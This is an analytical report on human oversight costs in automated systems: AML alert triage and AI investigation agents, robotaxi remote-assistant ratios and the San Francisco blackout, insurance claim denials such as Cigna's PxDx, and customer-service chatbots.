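A bank can lawfully raise an alert threshold if it has evidence that the alerts it would suppress are rarely worth reporting. Below-threshold tests can provide that evidence. In U.S. Bank's re-examination, about 9% of the suppressed alerts led to a report. At that rate, a random sample of 50 suppressed alerts would have a 99% chance of including at least one worth reporting, and would cost about $2,100. The bank then has to act on the result, which U.S. Bank did not do.

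Congress or regulators could also reduce the work by changing what banks must report. According to a FinCEN analysis cited by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, doubling the $5,000 minimum for suspicious activity reports would have cut the number of reports in 2018 by 21%.

Scoring alerts is more selective than raising a threshold. A model learns from past decisions which alerts tend to become reports, and the bank sends the highest-scoring alerts to experienced investigators and closes the lowest-scoring ones automatically. In 2020 Martin Jullum and colleagues tested a model on data from DNB, Norway's largest bank, and found that it outperformed the bank's existing method. The model did worse when they left out alerts that analysts had investigated and dismissed, so reviews that seemed wasted were still useful as training labels.

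HSBC has reported that the system it developed with Google produces 60% fewer alerts and finds two to four times as much suspicious activity. Both figures are the bank's own, but the second is useful because fewer alerts alone could mean that the system was missing more.

Researchers at Feedzai, which sells fraud software, reported in 2021 that a model that scores alerts could remove 80% of false positives while keeping over 90% of the alerts that deserved attention. Suppose a bank has 100,000 alerts a year, of which 4,000 should become reports. At those rates, the model would close 76,800 false positives and 400 alerts that should have become reports. If each closed alert would have needed only a $4 first look, the bank would save about $309,000, or $770 for each missed report. If reviewing each one would have cost $42, the bank would save $3.2 million, or $8,100 for each missed report.

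Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm the missed reports involved, which the bank rarely learns. The trade also creates a legal problem, because a bank that knows it is closing 400 reportable alerts a year is in much the same position as U.S. Bank was in 2011, unless it investigates samples of the closed alerts and adjusts the model when it finds too many reportable ones.

### AI agents as investigators

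In 2025 and 2026, software companies began selling AI agents that do much of the investigation. An agent collects the customer's transactions and profile, searches the news, compares the activity with known laundering methods and recommends closing or escalating the alert. It can also draft the report for a person to approve.

An agent costs little to run. If an investigation takes 30,000 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens, it costs 9 cents with GPT-6.2 Sol and 36 cents with GPT-6.2 Astra. At the higher price, an agent could have investigated all 24,179 of U.S. Bank's extra alerts for under $9,000. If 42% of the cases it escalated became reports, people would still have had to review about 5,000 cases and write 2,121 reports, which would have cost about $190,000. Cheap investigation would have removed most of the bank's financial reason for limiting alerts, although its investigators would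 have had more serious cases to handle.

That calculation assumes the agent escalates the right cases, and there is little independent evidence on how often agents do. Most published results come from suppliers and measure work saved. Nasdaq Verafin, for example, reported in 2025 that its agent for sanctions alerts cut review work by over 80%. Sanctions screening is also an easier task, because it compares names with an official list and a match is either right or wrong. Karataev (2026), in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks*, argues that success increasingly depends on recognising when not to trust machine-generated findings. An agent that writes a fluent explanation for every alert it closes could make this harder, because the reviewer sees a finished argument instead of the raw transactions.

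### What supervisors accept and require

US rules do not specify how many people must look at an alert. Banks need internal controls, independent testing, trained staff and a responsible officer, and they must report transactions that they know, suspect or have "reason to suspect" are illicit. FinCEN said in a 2020 notice that banks have no obligation to follow the six stages it described there. A bank can therefore automate the first look, but it remains responsible if the software closes an alert that gave the bank reason for suspicion.

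Documentation requirements have become lighter. In October 2025, FinCEN and four other regulators confirmed that banks do not have to record why they decided against filing a report, and that a short statement is usually enough if they choose to do so (FinCEN, 2025). FinCEN had earlier estimated that these records took 25 minutes a case, longer than the review itself, and cost about $39 million a year across all filers. The regulators also confirmed that a bank does not have to separately review a customer after each report to see whether the activity has continued. A bank that lets an AI agent close alerts still has good reason to keep records, because it needs them to reconstruct and test the agent's decisions.

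OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) replaced the regulators' guidance on managing models and withdrew a 2021 statement about models used to combat money laundering. The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the OCC describes as novel and rapidly evolving. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management*, the regulators plan to ask for information about such systems.

In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a rule that would count a bank's effective use of AI in its favour, according to Paul, Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*. The Federal Reserve followed with its own proposal in July. Under these proposals, supervisors would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures and give less attention to isolated ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). That might make banks less afraid of an AI agent occasionally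 closing an alert wrongly, though it would be little help to a bank that suppressed alerts for five years.

The European Union is stricter about records. Its Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, which applies from July 2027, requires banks to keep a record of each assessment of a suspicious transaction, whether or not they file a report. It allows automated decisions, including by AI systems, but requires meaningful human intervention when a bank refuses a customer or ends the relationship. An EU bank could let an agent clear an alert and keep the agent's reasoning on file, but it would have to involve a person before closing the account.

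### Why card fraud is easier to automate

When someone pays by card, the bank has to answer while the customer waits at the till. Mastercard says its own risk scoring takes under 50 milliseconds. A three-minute human review would be too slow, so a model approves the payment, blocks it or asks the customer to confirm it. Staff deal with disputed charges, customers who can't get a payment through, and unusual patterns that the model may not recognise.

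Asking the customer about a payment costs less than asking an analyst and is usually more accurate, because the customer normally knows whether they made it. If a bank processes a million payments a day and queries 1% of them, having analysts review those 10,000 payments at $2.79 each would cost $27,900 a day. Text messages at a cent each would cost $100. This fails when a criminal has tricked the customer into paying, because the customer will confirm the payment. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most victims of such scams, up to £85,000, which gives them a financial reason to have someone call the customer before a large, unusual transfer.

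A bank can also ask a suspected money launderer about the purpose of a payment or the source of the funds. US regulators confirmed in September 2026 that banks may do this as long as they do not reveal that they have filed a report. But a launderer has a reason to lie, so somebody has to check the answer.

The larger difference is that a bank can find out about its mistakes afterward. Andrea Dal Pozzolo and colleagues described in 2018 how card issuers learn from two sources. Investigators quickly label the small number of alerts they check, and cardholders dispute other charges over the following days and weeks. Suppose the bank with a million daily payments normally suffers 1,000 frauds a day, and dismissing its analysts raises this to 1,100. The increase is about three times the usual random variation, so the bank could detect it from a single day's payments once the disputes had arrived.

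Successful money laundering produces no such complaint, because the launderer is satisfied, the bank earns its fees, and the victims of the original crime don't know where the money went. U.S. Bank's limits were in place by 2009, but the penalties didn't come until 2018.

Banks also get little feedback on the reports they file. In the institute's 2018 survey, a median of 4% of reports led to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement. Money Laundering News' *U.K. Think Tank Report Criticizes International AML Reporting Regimes* quotes an earlier study's criticism that the authorities have no way to tell a bank whether a report produced a lead. Supervisors therefore judge reports largely by how well banks write them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Making SARs More Effective*.

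This makes it hard to show that the analysts are worth their cost. A report that takes 21.41 hours at $50 an hour costs about $1,070. If only 4% lead to an inquiry, banks spend about $27,000 for each report that does. But investigators can use a report without contacting the bank. The Cato Institute (2026), which objects to searches of the database without warrants, reports that authorised users searched it 63.9 million times in a year. It adds that FinCEN's main evidence of effectiveness is a survey in which 90% of law enforcement officials said they valued the data. In 2024 GAO called for a consistent way to track the outcomes of efforts against illicit finance, which would provide better evidence for either side.

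It is equally hard to show that an AI agent could safely replace the analysts. A bank can measure how often the agent agrees with them, but an agent that agrees 99% of the time may share their blind spots. That risk may be acceptable for routine first looks, because people can investigate a sample of the alerts it closes. Sampling works less well for transactions that never raised an alert, because laundering is so rare among them that a sample would probably include none, and an investigator might not recognise it if it did. Banks can instead test the whole system with invented laundering schemes, although this covers only the methods that somebody has thought of.

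## How many robotaxis can one remote assistant support?

Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, has about one remote assistant on duty for every 43 cars in its fleet, or roughly one for every 20 that are driving at any moment. The number of assistants a company needs depends on how often cars send requests, how long each request takes, and how long a stopped car can wait for an answer.

### Assistance, remote driving and field work

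A robotaxi's software drives the car. When it meets something ambiguous, such as a blocked lane, it sends a request to a remote assistant, who looks at the camera images and answers a question or suggests a path. The software then accepts or rejects the advice. In remote driving, by contrast, a person steers, accelerates and brakes over a wireless link, and can handle only one car at a time.

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about remote assistance. Their replies are published together with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). Waymo wrote that its assistants never drive the cars. It has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but said it had used the tool only in training. Tesla lets its operators take control as a last resort, at up to 10 mph.

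The safety engineer Philip Koopman thinks the distinction between remote assistance and remote driving is weaker than companies suggest. His *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (2025) describes a Waymo assistant in San Francisco who told a car that a red light was green. The car entered the intersection, which led to a mishap with a crossing vehicle. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites a federal finding that another Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after an assistant gave it wrong information. The software doesn't reliably reject bad advice, so a company can't safely assign more cars to each assistant just by having assistants answer faster.

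The ratio of cars to remote assistants also leaves out most of the staff. *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (2025) distinguishes the remote operator from a fleet manager, who schedules trips, sends cars to charge and passes on requests. Salvador (2026), in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics*, adds workers for field response, maintenance, cleaning and customer support.

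### Waymo's 70 assistants

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time. They support 3,000 cars, which drive over four million miles and provide over 400,000 rides a week.

Staffing 70 posts around the clock takes 11,760 hours a week. That requires 294 people working 40 hours each, or about 360 if each is available 1,700 hours a year, as assumed earlier. This staffing provides 204 hours of assistants' time per car per year, or 1.8 minutes per ride. At $40 an hour, that time would cost $1.18 per ride. About half the assistants work in the Philippines. If they cost $5 an hour, as assumed earlier for offshore reviewers, the average drops to 66 cents per ride.

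Dividing the whole fleet by the number of assistants overstates how many cars each one supports at once, because some cars are always charging, parked or in the depot. Four million miles a week is about 23,800 miles an hour. If cars average 15 mph including stops, about 1,590 are driving at any moment, or 23 per assistant. At 20 mph, it's 1,190 cars, or 17 per assistant. Both figures are averages over the week. Waymo plans its staffing by city and time of day, but has not published how the number of assistants varies around 70.

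All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often assistants intervene. Waymo also treats its ratio as confidential, so the figure of 43 comes from dividing one published number by another. Waymo argues that a raw count of requests would mean little because the software resolves the vast majority before an assistant answers. That is a fair objection, but Waymo could publish the number of requests that assistants answer.

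Waymo is the only one of the seven with assistants overseas. The median one-way delay is 250 milliseconds from abroad and 150 from its US centres. Markey considers this a safety risk, and according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), he asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate the industry. An extra tenth of a second matters much less for advice that takes seconds to give than it would for remote driving. The division of work probably matters more for staffing, because only a US-based team handles collisions, police and towing, so the 70 assistants are not interchangeable.

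### Required and achieved ratios elsewhere

Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars, according to an AV Market Strategist analysis reprinted by Human Progress. They have since loosened the rule. Pony.ai said in early 2025 that it had reached 20 cars per operator and was aiming for 30 by the end of the year.

Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi business, said in 2023 that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, and that cars received help 2% to 4% of the time. An assistant who was never idle could therefore have supported 25 to 50 cars. The New York Times reported that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per car, whereas Waymo has about 300 assistants, or 0.1 per car. This suggests that the ratio of assistants to cars covers only a small part of the operations workforce.

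| Company or rule | Cars per remote worker on duty | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier Chinese rule | 3 | Required |
| Cruise, 2023 | 15 to 20 | Achieved, company statement |
| Pony.ai, early 2025 | 20 | Achieved, company statement |
| Pony.ai, end of 2025 | 30 | Target |
| Waymo, February 2026 | 43 | Achieved, calculated from the whole fleet |
| Tesla, March 2026 | – | Withheld |

These figures cover different kinds of work. A Chinese "safety operator" may have to watch several cars continuously, while Waymo's assistants wait for requests. There is even less evidence on Baidu and WeRide. ChoZan's *China's Robotaxi Market* puts WeRide's fleet at more than 1,800 robotaxis in July 2026 and Pony.ai's at 1,975 in June, and reports 3.2 million driverless rides for Baidu in the first quarter. It gives no staffing ratio for any of them. If Pony.ai has met its target, it needs about 66 operators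 on duty, close to Waymo's number, although its fleet is two-thirds the size of Waymo's.

### Working out the ratio

If each driving car sends r requests an hour that reach a person, and each takes m minutes, then

cars per assistant = 60u / (r × m)

where u is the assistants' utilisation. With two one-minute requests an hour, an assistant who was always busy could support 30 cars. But then cars would wait a long time for answers, possibly in a traffic lane. Suppose the company wants at least 95% of requests to find a free assistant immediately. The Erlang C formula then gives the following.

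| Cars driving | Assistants needed | Cars per assistant | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4 | 7.5 | 25% |
| 300 | 17 | 18 | 59% |
| 1,500 | 64 | 23 | 78% |
| 15,000 | 540 | 28 | 93% |

The row for 1,500 cars resembles Waymo's operation, though other combinations, such as four half-minute requests an hour, would fit equally well. Expanding the fleet further would only slightly increase the number of cars each assistant can support. Reducing requests would increase it far more. If each car sent one request an hour instead of two, 35 assistants could support the 1,500 cars, or about 43 cars each. Software can remove whole types of request. Motional told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now, after its cars got better at changing lanes and going around obstacles.

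Older estimates assumed far too few requests. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) assumes one five-minute request per 397 hours of driving and concludes that 19,072 operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States. Under those assumptions, one assistant could support at most 4,764 cars driving at once, more than 200 times Waymo's apparent ratio. The 397-hour figure comes from Waymo's 2018 record of disengagements during tests in California, which counts the times the software stopped driving but not the times a car only requested advice.

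The Erlang formula also assumes that requests arrive independently. Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, model a remote support centre where they arrive in batches. Staff numbers grow more slowly than the number of batches, but in direct proportion to batch size, so treating a batch as a slightly busier hour always leaves the centre understaffed. Their formula for the variance turns the square-root rule into

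assistants = R + β√(R(n + 1)/2)

where R is the load and n the number of requests in a batch. For the 1,500 cars, R is 50, and β = 2 gives the 64 assistants in the table if requests come singly. If the same requests arrive 20 at a time, perhaps because each road closure stops 20 cars, the company needs about 96, and the ratio falls from 23 to 16.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in its early days the company had programmed them to ask a remote assistant for confirmation in some cases. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog.

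A Waymo manager told city supervisors at a hearing in March that the cars did fairly well at first. By evening, the cars were encountering more dark traffic signals and sending more requests, remote assistants were taking longer to answer, and some cars remained stopped in the middle of intersections. Waymo eventually suspended service and brought the cars back to its depots in groups.

Waymo's data show 1,593 robotaxi stoppages. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, reports that each lasted at least two minutes. The company told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 cars entered the affected area, so some stopped more than once. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to be counting stoppages.

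Somebody had to retrieve a car by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City staff called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. State law requires an answer within 30 seconds, according to the supervisor who led the hearing. In January, Waymo had told the state regulator of a "small number of instances" of obstruction, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

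Seventy assistants might have been able to handle the total amount of work. Even if every crossing and stoppage had taken an assistant one minute, the total would have been about 143 hours. That would have occupied 13 people if spread evenly from noon to 11 p.m., or 48 if concentrated in three evening hours, on top of the usual requests from other cities. Only 14 of the 64 assistants in the example above are free at a typical moment.

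Waymo's handling of the queue may have made the delays worse. Smith suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause spiralling delays, beyond those a staff shortage would cause. Smith also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. If an assistant clears a car at the back of such a jam, it still can't move until another assistant clears the one in front. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that what happened during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

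Waymo has since changed the rule that caused the requests. In a regional outage it can now notify the whole fleet, and the cars cross dark intersections without asking an assistant. It has also given hotline staff more training and introduced a system for prioritizing problems. It would not tell the supervisors when it would have more staff for emergencies.

Removing the requests is much cheaper than keeping hundreds of assistants on standby, and it is probably the right fix for dark traffic lights. But nobody then checks the software's judgment at those intersections, so safety there depends on how well Waymo has tested it. An earthquake could also create situations that the cars haven't been programmed to handle. Zoox has a more general safeguard. It monitors how busy its assistants are and, when they are overloaded, adds staff, moves requests to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis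 available. Taking cars off the road early loses fares, but it limits requests to what the staff can answer.

### The Wuhan stoppage

On 31 March 2026, nearly 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Robotaxi Firms Race to Cut Costs* (2026). ChoZan puts the number at 100 or more and attributes the stoppage to a system failure. Police reported no injuries, and passengers could get out safely, but the stopped cars disrupted traffic.

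More remote assistants would have shortened the queue in San Francisco, where the cars could still drive. They might have helped little in Wuhan if the failure left the cars unable to act on advice. Recovery would then depend on the number of field crews. If a crew takes 30 minutes to recover one car, ten crews need five hours to clear 100 cars, however many remote assistants are on duty.

The stoppage also affected Baidu's competitors. Chinese authorities ordered safety inspections in April and reportedly suspended new permits for autonomous vehicles. Pony.ai's and WeRide's existing services continued, and some cities later resumed issuing permits.

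### What a better ratio saves

*Modeling the operational and labor costs of autonomous robotaxi services* (Kaplan, Nurullaeva and Helveston, 2024) compares the costs of a conventional taxi service and a robotaxi service, using models built from observations, documents and 27 expert interviews. In the models, labour remained a significant cost for robotaxis, though they were still cheaper to operate than taxis. Costs were very sensitive to the number of cars per worker when that number was low, but companies reached economies of scale relatively quickly.

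The table shows why, using Waymo's 133 rides per car per week and assistants at $40 an hour, day and night.

| Cars per assistant on duty | Cost per car per year | Cost per ride |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $116,800 | $16.85 |
| 20 | $17,520 | $2.53 |
| 43 | $8,149 | $1.18 |
| 100 | $3,504 | $0.51 |

Going from 3 cars per assistant to 20 saves $14.32 a ride, while going from 43 to 100 saves 67 cents. China's old rule of three cars per operator would have taken most of a car's revenue even at low wages. Pony.ai reported that its newest cars in Shenzhen covered their own costs, including remote and ground staff, on revenue of 338 yuan (about $49) per car per day. At $5 an hour, round-the-clock operators would cost $40 per car per day with three cars per operator, and $6 with 20.

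Once each assistant supports a reasonably large number of cars, the number of rides each car gives matters more than raising that ratio further. Kaplan and colleagues found that the share of time a car is in productive use and its annual mileage had the most influence on whether robotaxis could compete. Suppose a car costs $60,000 a year to own, insure and maintain. At Waymo's 19 rides a day, that is $8.65 a ride. At 23 rides a day, the average for Pony.ai's cars in Shenzhen, it is $7.15. The $1.50 difference is more than Waymo would save per ride by eliminating all its remote assistants.

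Kaplan and colleagues also estimate that replacing taxis with robotaxis would remove 57% to 76% of frontline jobs, and that the remaining jobs would tend to pay more. According to Salvador's summary of *A Systems Perspective on AI-Driven Labor Transitions* (Kaplan, Szajnfarber and Helveston, 2026), some of a driver's tasks are spread across several roles, others are combined into one, and some new jobs exist only to support the automated system. For example, a taxi driver would notice a dirty seat and wipe it, but in a robotaxi service an assistant may check the camera and a cleaner at the depot wipes the seat.

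At its February volume, Waymo would save about $14 million a year by going from 43 cars per assistant to 100. If its average fare is $20, it would lose $16 million in fares during a two-week suspension after another blackout.

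## How much human handling remains in insurance claims and customer service?

At two firms that have automated heavily, people still handle between a third and a half of cases. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, reported in 2024 that its AI assistant handled two-thirds of customer service chats. Lemonade, an American insurer that sells mostly online, said in 2025 that software settled about 55% of its claims from start to finish. The cases left to people tend to take longer, so they can account for most of the cost.

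### Why savings fall short of the forecast

If an AI system sees every case first and passes some of them to people, then

average cost = a + e × h

where a is the AI cost per case, e the share of cases escalated and h the human cost of an escalated case. With AI at $1, a person at $8 and 40% of cases escalated, the average is $4.20. A firm that used to pay people $8 for every case would expect to save nearly half.

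That forecast assumes that escalated cases cost the same as the old average. Suppose the easiest 60% of cases used to cost $5 each and the other 40% cost $12.50, for an average of $8. If the AI system settles the easy ones, the cases left for people cost $12.50 each.

| Assumption, each added to the one above | Average cost | Saving against $8 |
|---|---|---|
| Escalated cases cost the old average | $4.20 | 47.5% |
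| Escalated cases are the hard ones | $6.00 | 25% |
| Hard cases need staff who cost 20% more | $7.00 | 12.5% |
| A tenth of the cases AI closed come back to a person, at $8 each | $7.48 | 6.5% |

The same error leads to understaffing. Assuming labor costs $40 an hour, the average case used to take 12 minutes and a hard one takes almost 19, so the hard 40% of cases made up 62.5% of the old workload. A firm that automates the other 60% of cases and dismisses 60% of its staff has about a third fewer people than it needs. If it also keeps its old target of 12 minutes a case, the remaining staff will have to rush the hard cases.

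### How insurers sort claims

Software can pay a claim for a stolen phone without human involvement, after checking that the policy was in force, that it covers theft and that the amount is below a set limit. If a fraud model finds something suspicious, such as a photo that also appears in an earlier claim, the claim goes to an investigator. Health insurers can also deny a claim for lack of medical necessity, which means they accept that the treatment took place but not that the patient needed it.

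The Florida House of Representatives' *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026) cites surveys in which 88% of car insurers and 70% of home insurers said they used or planned to use AI, including to read accident photos, estimate settlements and detect fraud.

The usual measure of an insurer's handling costs is loss adjustment expense (the cost of adjusters, investigators and lawyers) as a share of premiums. US property and casualty insurers typically spend about 10%, or $100 on a $1,000 policy. Lemonade reported about 7% in 2025. Automation probably explains part of the gap, but Lemonade also sells a lot of renters' and pet insurance, which leads to fewer lawsuits than business liability cover. The ratio also falls when an insurer raises prices. If handling costs stay at $100 and the premium rises from $1,000 to $1,200, the ratio drops from 10% to 8.3% without any efficiency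 gain.

A low ratio of handling costs to premiums can even be a bad sign. If an insurer cuts handling costs from 10% of premiums to 7%, but pays so many inflated claims that its losses rise from 70% to 74%, it is worse off by 1% of premiums.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A system called PxDx checked whether the diagnosis on each claim was on a list of those that justified the procedure. If it wasn't, a doctor signed the denial as part of a batch, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

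The reason was the cost of review. Normally a nurse screened a claim and a doctor examined it, and former executives put the cost of processing a denial at a few hundred dollars. Paying for a cheap test therefore cost Cigna less than denying it. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list and estimated that doing so would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Ordinary reviews of those claims, at $200 each, would have cost $3.6 million, so the denials would have saved money only if doctors barely looked at them.

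At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. At three minutes each, they would take 15,000 hours and cost $2.25 million at $150 an hour.

Cigna (2023) called the news coverage of PxDx inaccurate. It said that PxDx applies to about 50 low-cost procedures and that software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. According to Cigna, the review happens after treatment, so no patient goes without care, and a doctor's office can resubmit a claim with a corrected code. Cigna also said that PxDx only matches codes and involves no AI or algorithms, and that the savings go to employers and other clients. It told ProPublica that it was incorrect to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but it did not give a different figure for the time they spent.

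The value of the review depends little on whether PxDx counts as AI. A doctor who never opens the file can't see that the patient's records justify a test, so the detection rate is close to zero. By the review rule, such a check isn't worth even the five cents of a doctor's time it takes. If ProPublica's account is right, Cigna was mainly paying for a signature, since many states require a doctor to review a medical denial. One patient, a physician, appealed the denial of a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, and an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

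Patients sued Cigna in July 2023 over its PxDx algorithm. Their health plans promised a decision by a medical director, and Cigna argued that PxDx complied because doctors used it. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language.

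This was a preliminary ruling that took the plaintiffs' allegations as true. Because the plaintiffs did not answer Cigna's evidence, the judge also found that PxDx had not processed the insurance claims of three of the six. According to Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed*, the judge dismissed the legal claims for unpaid benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them.

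By August 2026 two plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, partly through software-assisted document review. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed March 2027 as the final deadline for arguments over whether the case can cover other patients. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

### Laws that require a clinician to deny

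More than a dozen states now have rules on AI in coverage decisions. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) counts seven states that passed such laws in 2026, while Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) counts six, including Minnesota, which RISE leaves out.

Most of these laws restrict denials but not approvals. In Washington, AI may approve a request for treatment, but only a licensed provider may deny one as medically unnecessary (Washington Senate Democrats, *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law*, 2026). Georgia will require a licensed provider to approve each denial from January 2027. Arizona's 2025 law requires a provider to review a claim independently before the insurer denies it (Kansas Legislative Research Department, *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance*, 2026). From 2028, Illinois will require human review whenever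 an insurer "downcodes" a claim, which means paying for a cheaper service than the one billed.

Reviewing only denials is much cheaper than reviewing every request. Insurers on the federal marketplaces denied 18% of requests for advance approval in 2025, according to Becker's *Where prior authorization stands*. If a doctor at $150 an hour spends ten minutes on each denial, the cost is $25 per denial, or $4.50 averaged over all requests. The new laws should add less than this, because many insurers already had to involve a doctor.

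Florida's legislative staff called the cost of a similar bill to private firms "indeterminate". According to the Washington State Hospital Association, Washington's bill stalled in 2025 over its cost to the state, which also insures public employees, and supporters then worked to reduce that cost.

The laws will also increase what insurers pay out. If every denial needs a $25 review, an insurer has no financial reason to deny a $20 claim. Some of the laws' cost will therefore come from higher payments rather than reviews. Insurers will pay more small claims, including some for tests patients didn't need.

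A law that requires a clinician's decision can still allow 1.2-second reviews if nobody checks how the clinician reached it. Florida's bill would have made such reviews easier to detect. It required the reviewer to analyse the claim independently of any AI system, and the insurer to record who made each decision, with the date and time. An examiner who found 50 denials recorded by one reviewer within ten seconds would have known that the reviewer had not analysed each claim. The bill passed the Florida House in March 2026 but died in the Senate eight days later, according to FastDemocracy's *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials*.

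State insurance laws generally don't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most insured Americans under 65. Medical necessity is also a minor reason for denial. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy group KFF, found that it made up only 5% of the reasons marketplace insurers gave for denying in-network claims. Administrative problems, such as missing information, made up 25%.

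### Wrong payments and wrong denials

Few patients appeal, so an insurer learns of only a small share of its wrongful denials. The table combines KFF's marketplace figures with figures from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* and from a federal inspector general's report, as summarized by the medical society PALTmed (2026). Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of the US public insurance scheme for older people.

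| Decisions | Denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace claims after treatment, 2024 | 19% | Under 1% | 34% |
| Medicare Advantage, approval before treatment, 2024 | Nearly 8% | 11.5% | 81%, at least in part |
| Medicare Advantage, admission to a skilled nursing facility, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% |

As with content moderation, success rates on appeal are poor evidence about the decisions nobody contests, but they do give a minimum for the share of all decisions that were wrong. People appealed 18% of nursing facility denials, and insurers reversed 95% of those, or about 17% of all such denials. Some of those reversals may have followed late paperwork. But if even a fifth of the unappealed denials were also wrong, the total wrongly denied would be about a third.

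Wrongful denials justify a much higher review rate than wrongful payments. Medicare pays an average of $16,000 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care*. If 17% of denials are wrong and a half-hour review by a doctor catches 80% of the mistakes, each $75 review restores about $2,200 of care on average. Reviewing every denial makes sense even before counting the harm of going without care. If 2% of automatic $20 payments are wrong, a $2 review with the same catch rate prevents an average loss of 32 cents. Checking a sample of these payments is enough, and the insurer can often recover an overpayment later.

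Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If it wrongly denied 100 tests at $350 each and paid only for the five that were appealed, it or its clients would keep $33,250 of the $35,000 they owed. Resubmitted claims would reduce that amount, but insurers would still have little reason to review denials carefully unless a law or a court required it.

### Klarna's assistant and its return to hiring

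Customer service has fewer legal constraints, and customers usually complain when they don't get an answer. Klarna's AI assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. The company said this equaled the work of 700 full-time agents and would add $40 million to its profit in 2024. It also reported that repeat inquiries fell 25% and that customers finished their conversations in under two minutes, down from 11.

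The 11 minutes can't be labour time. At that rate, 2.3 million chats would take about 420,000 hours, or 600 hours a month for each of the 700 agents. If an agent works about 140 hours a month, each chat took under three minutes of work, probably because agents handle several chats at once and customers are slow to reply. The expected profit also suggests that each chat took little labour, since $40 million is about $1.45 a chat over a year at the first month's volume. A firm that handles chats this cheaply would save very little with an AI system that costs $1 a chat.

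In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people for flexible remote work so that customers could always reach a person. It kept expanding its AI assistant, although the press widely described the hiring as a reversal. Later that year Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million. Klarna had also reported that customer service costs fell from 32 cents per transaction in early 2023 to 19 cents in early 2025. That figure is per purchase, so it could fall because each contact cost less or because fewer customers needed help.

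In 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 job cuts after introducing a voice bot that it said had reduced calls. The staff union replied that calls were rising and that team leaders were answering phones. Within weeks the bank apologised and offered the employees their jobs back.

### Cases that are neither solved nor escalated

An escalation rate can be low partly because some customers give up. Salesforce, which sells customer service software and uses it on its own help site, reported in early 2025 that its AI agent had handled 380,000 conversations, resolved 84% and escalated 2%. The other 14% were neither resolved nor escalated. Salesforce introduced the product at $2 a conversation. If a person costs $8 a conversation, the average cost per case is $2.16 when only the 2% reach a person, and $3.28 when the other 14% later phone the company.

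A conversation counted as resolved may not have solved the customer's problem. Intercom charges 99 cents for each conversation its AI agent resolves, including those where the customer leaves without asking for more help. Some of those customers have their answer, but others still need help. A firm can tell them apart by counting how many contact it again about the same problem, through any channel, within, say, a week.

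Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025 that the company had cut its support staff from about 9,000 to 5,000. The remaining staff clearly still did far more of the work than a 2% escalation rate suggests, presumably because many customers with difficult problems never started with the AI agent.

### From a few calls to all of them

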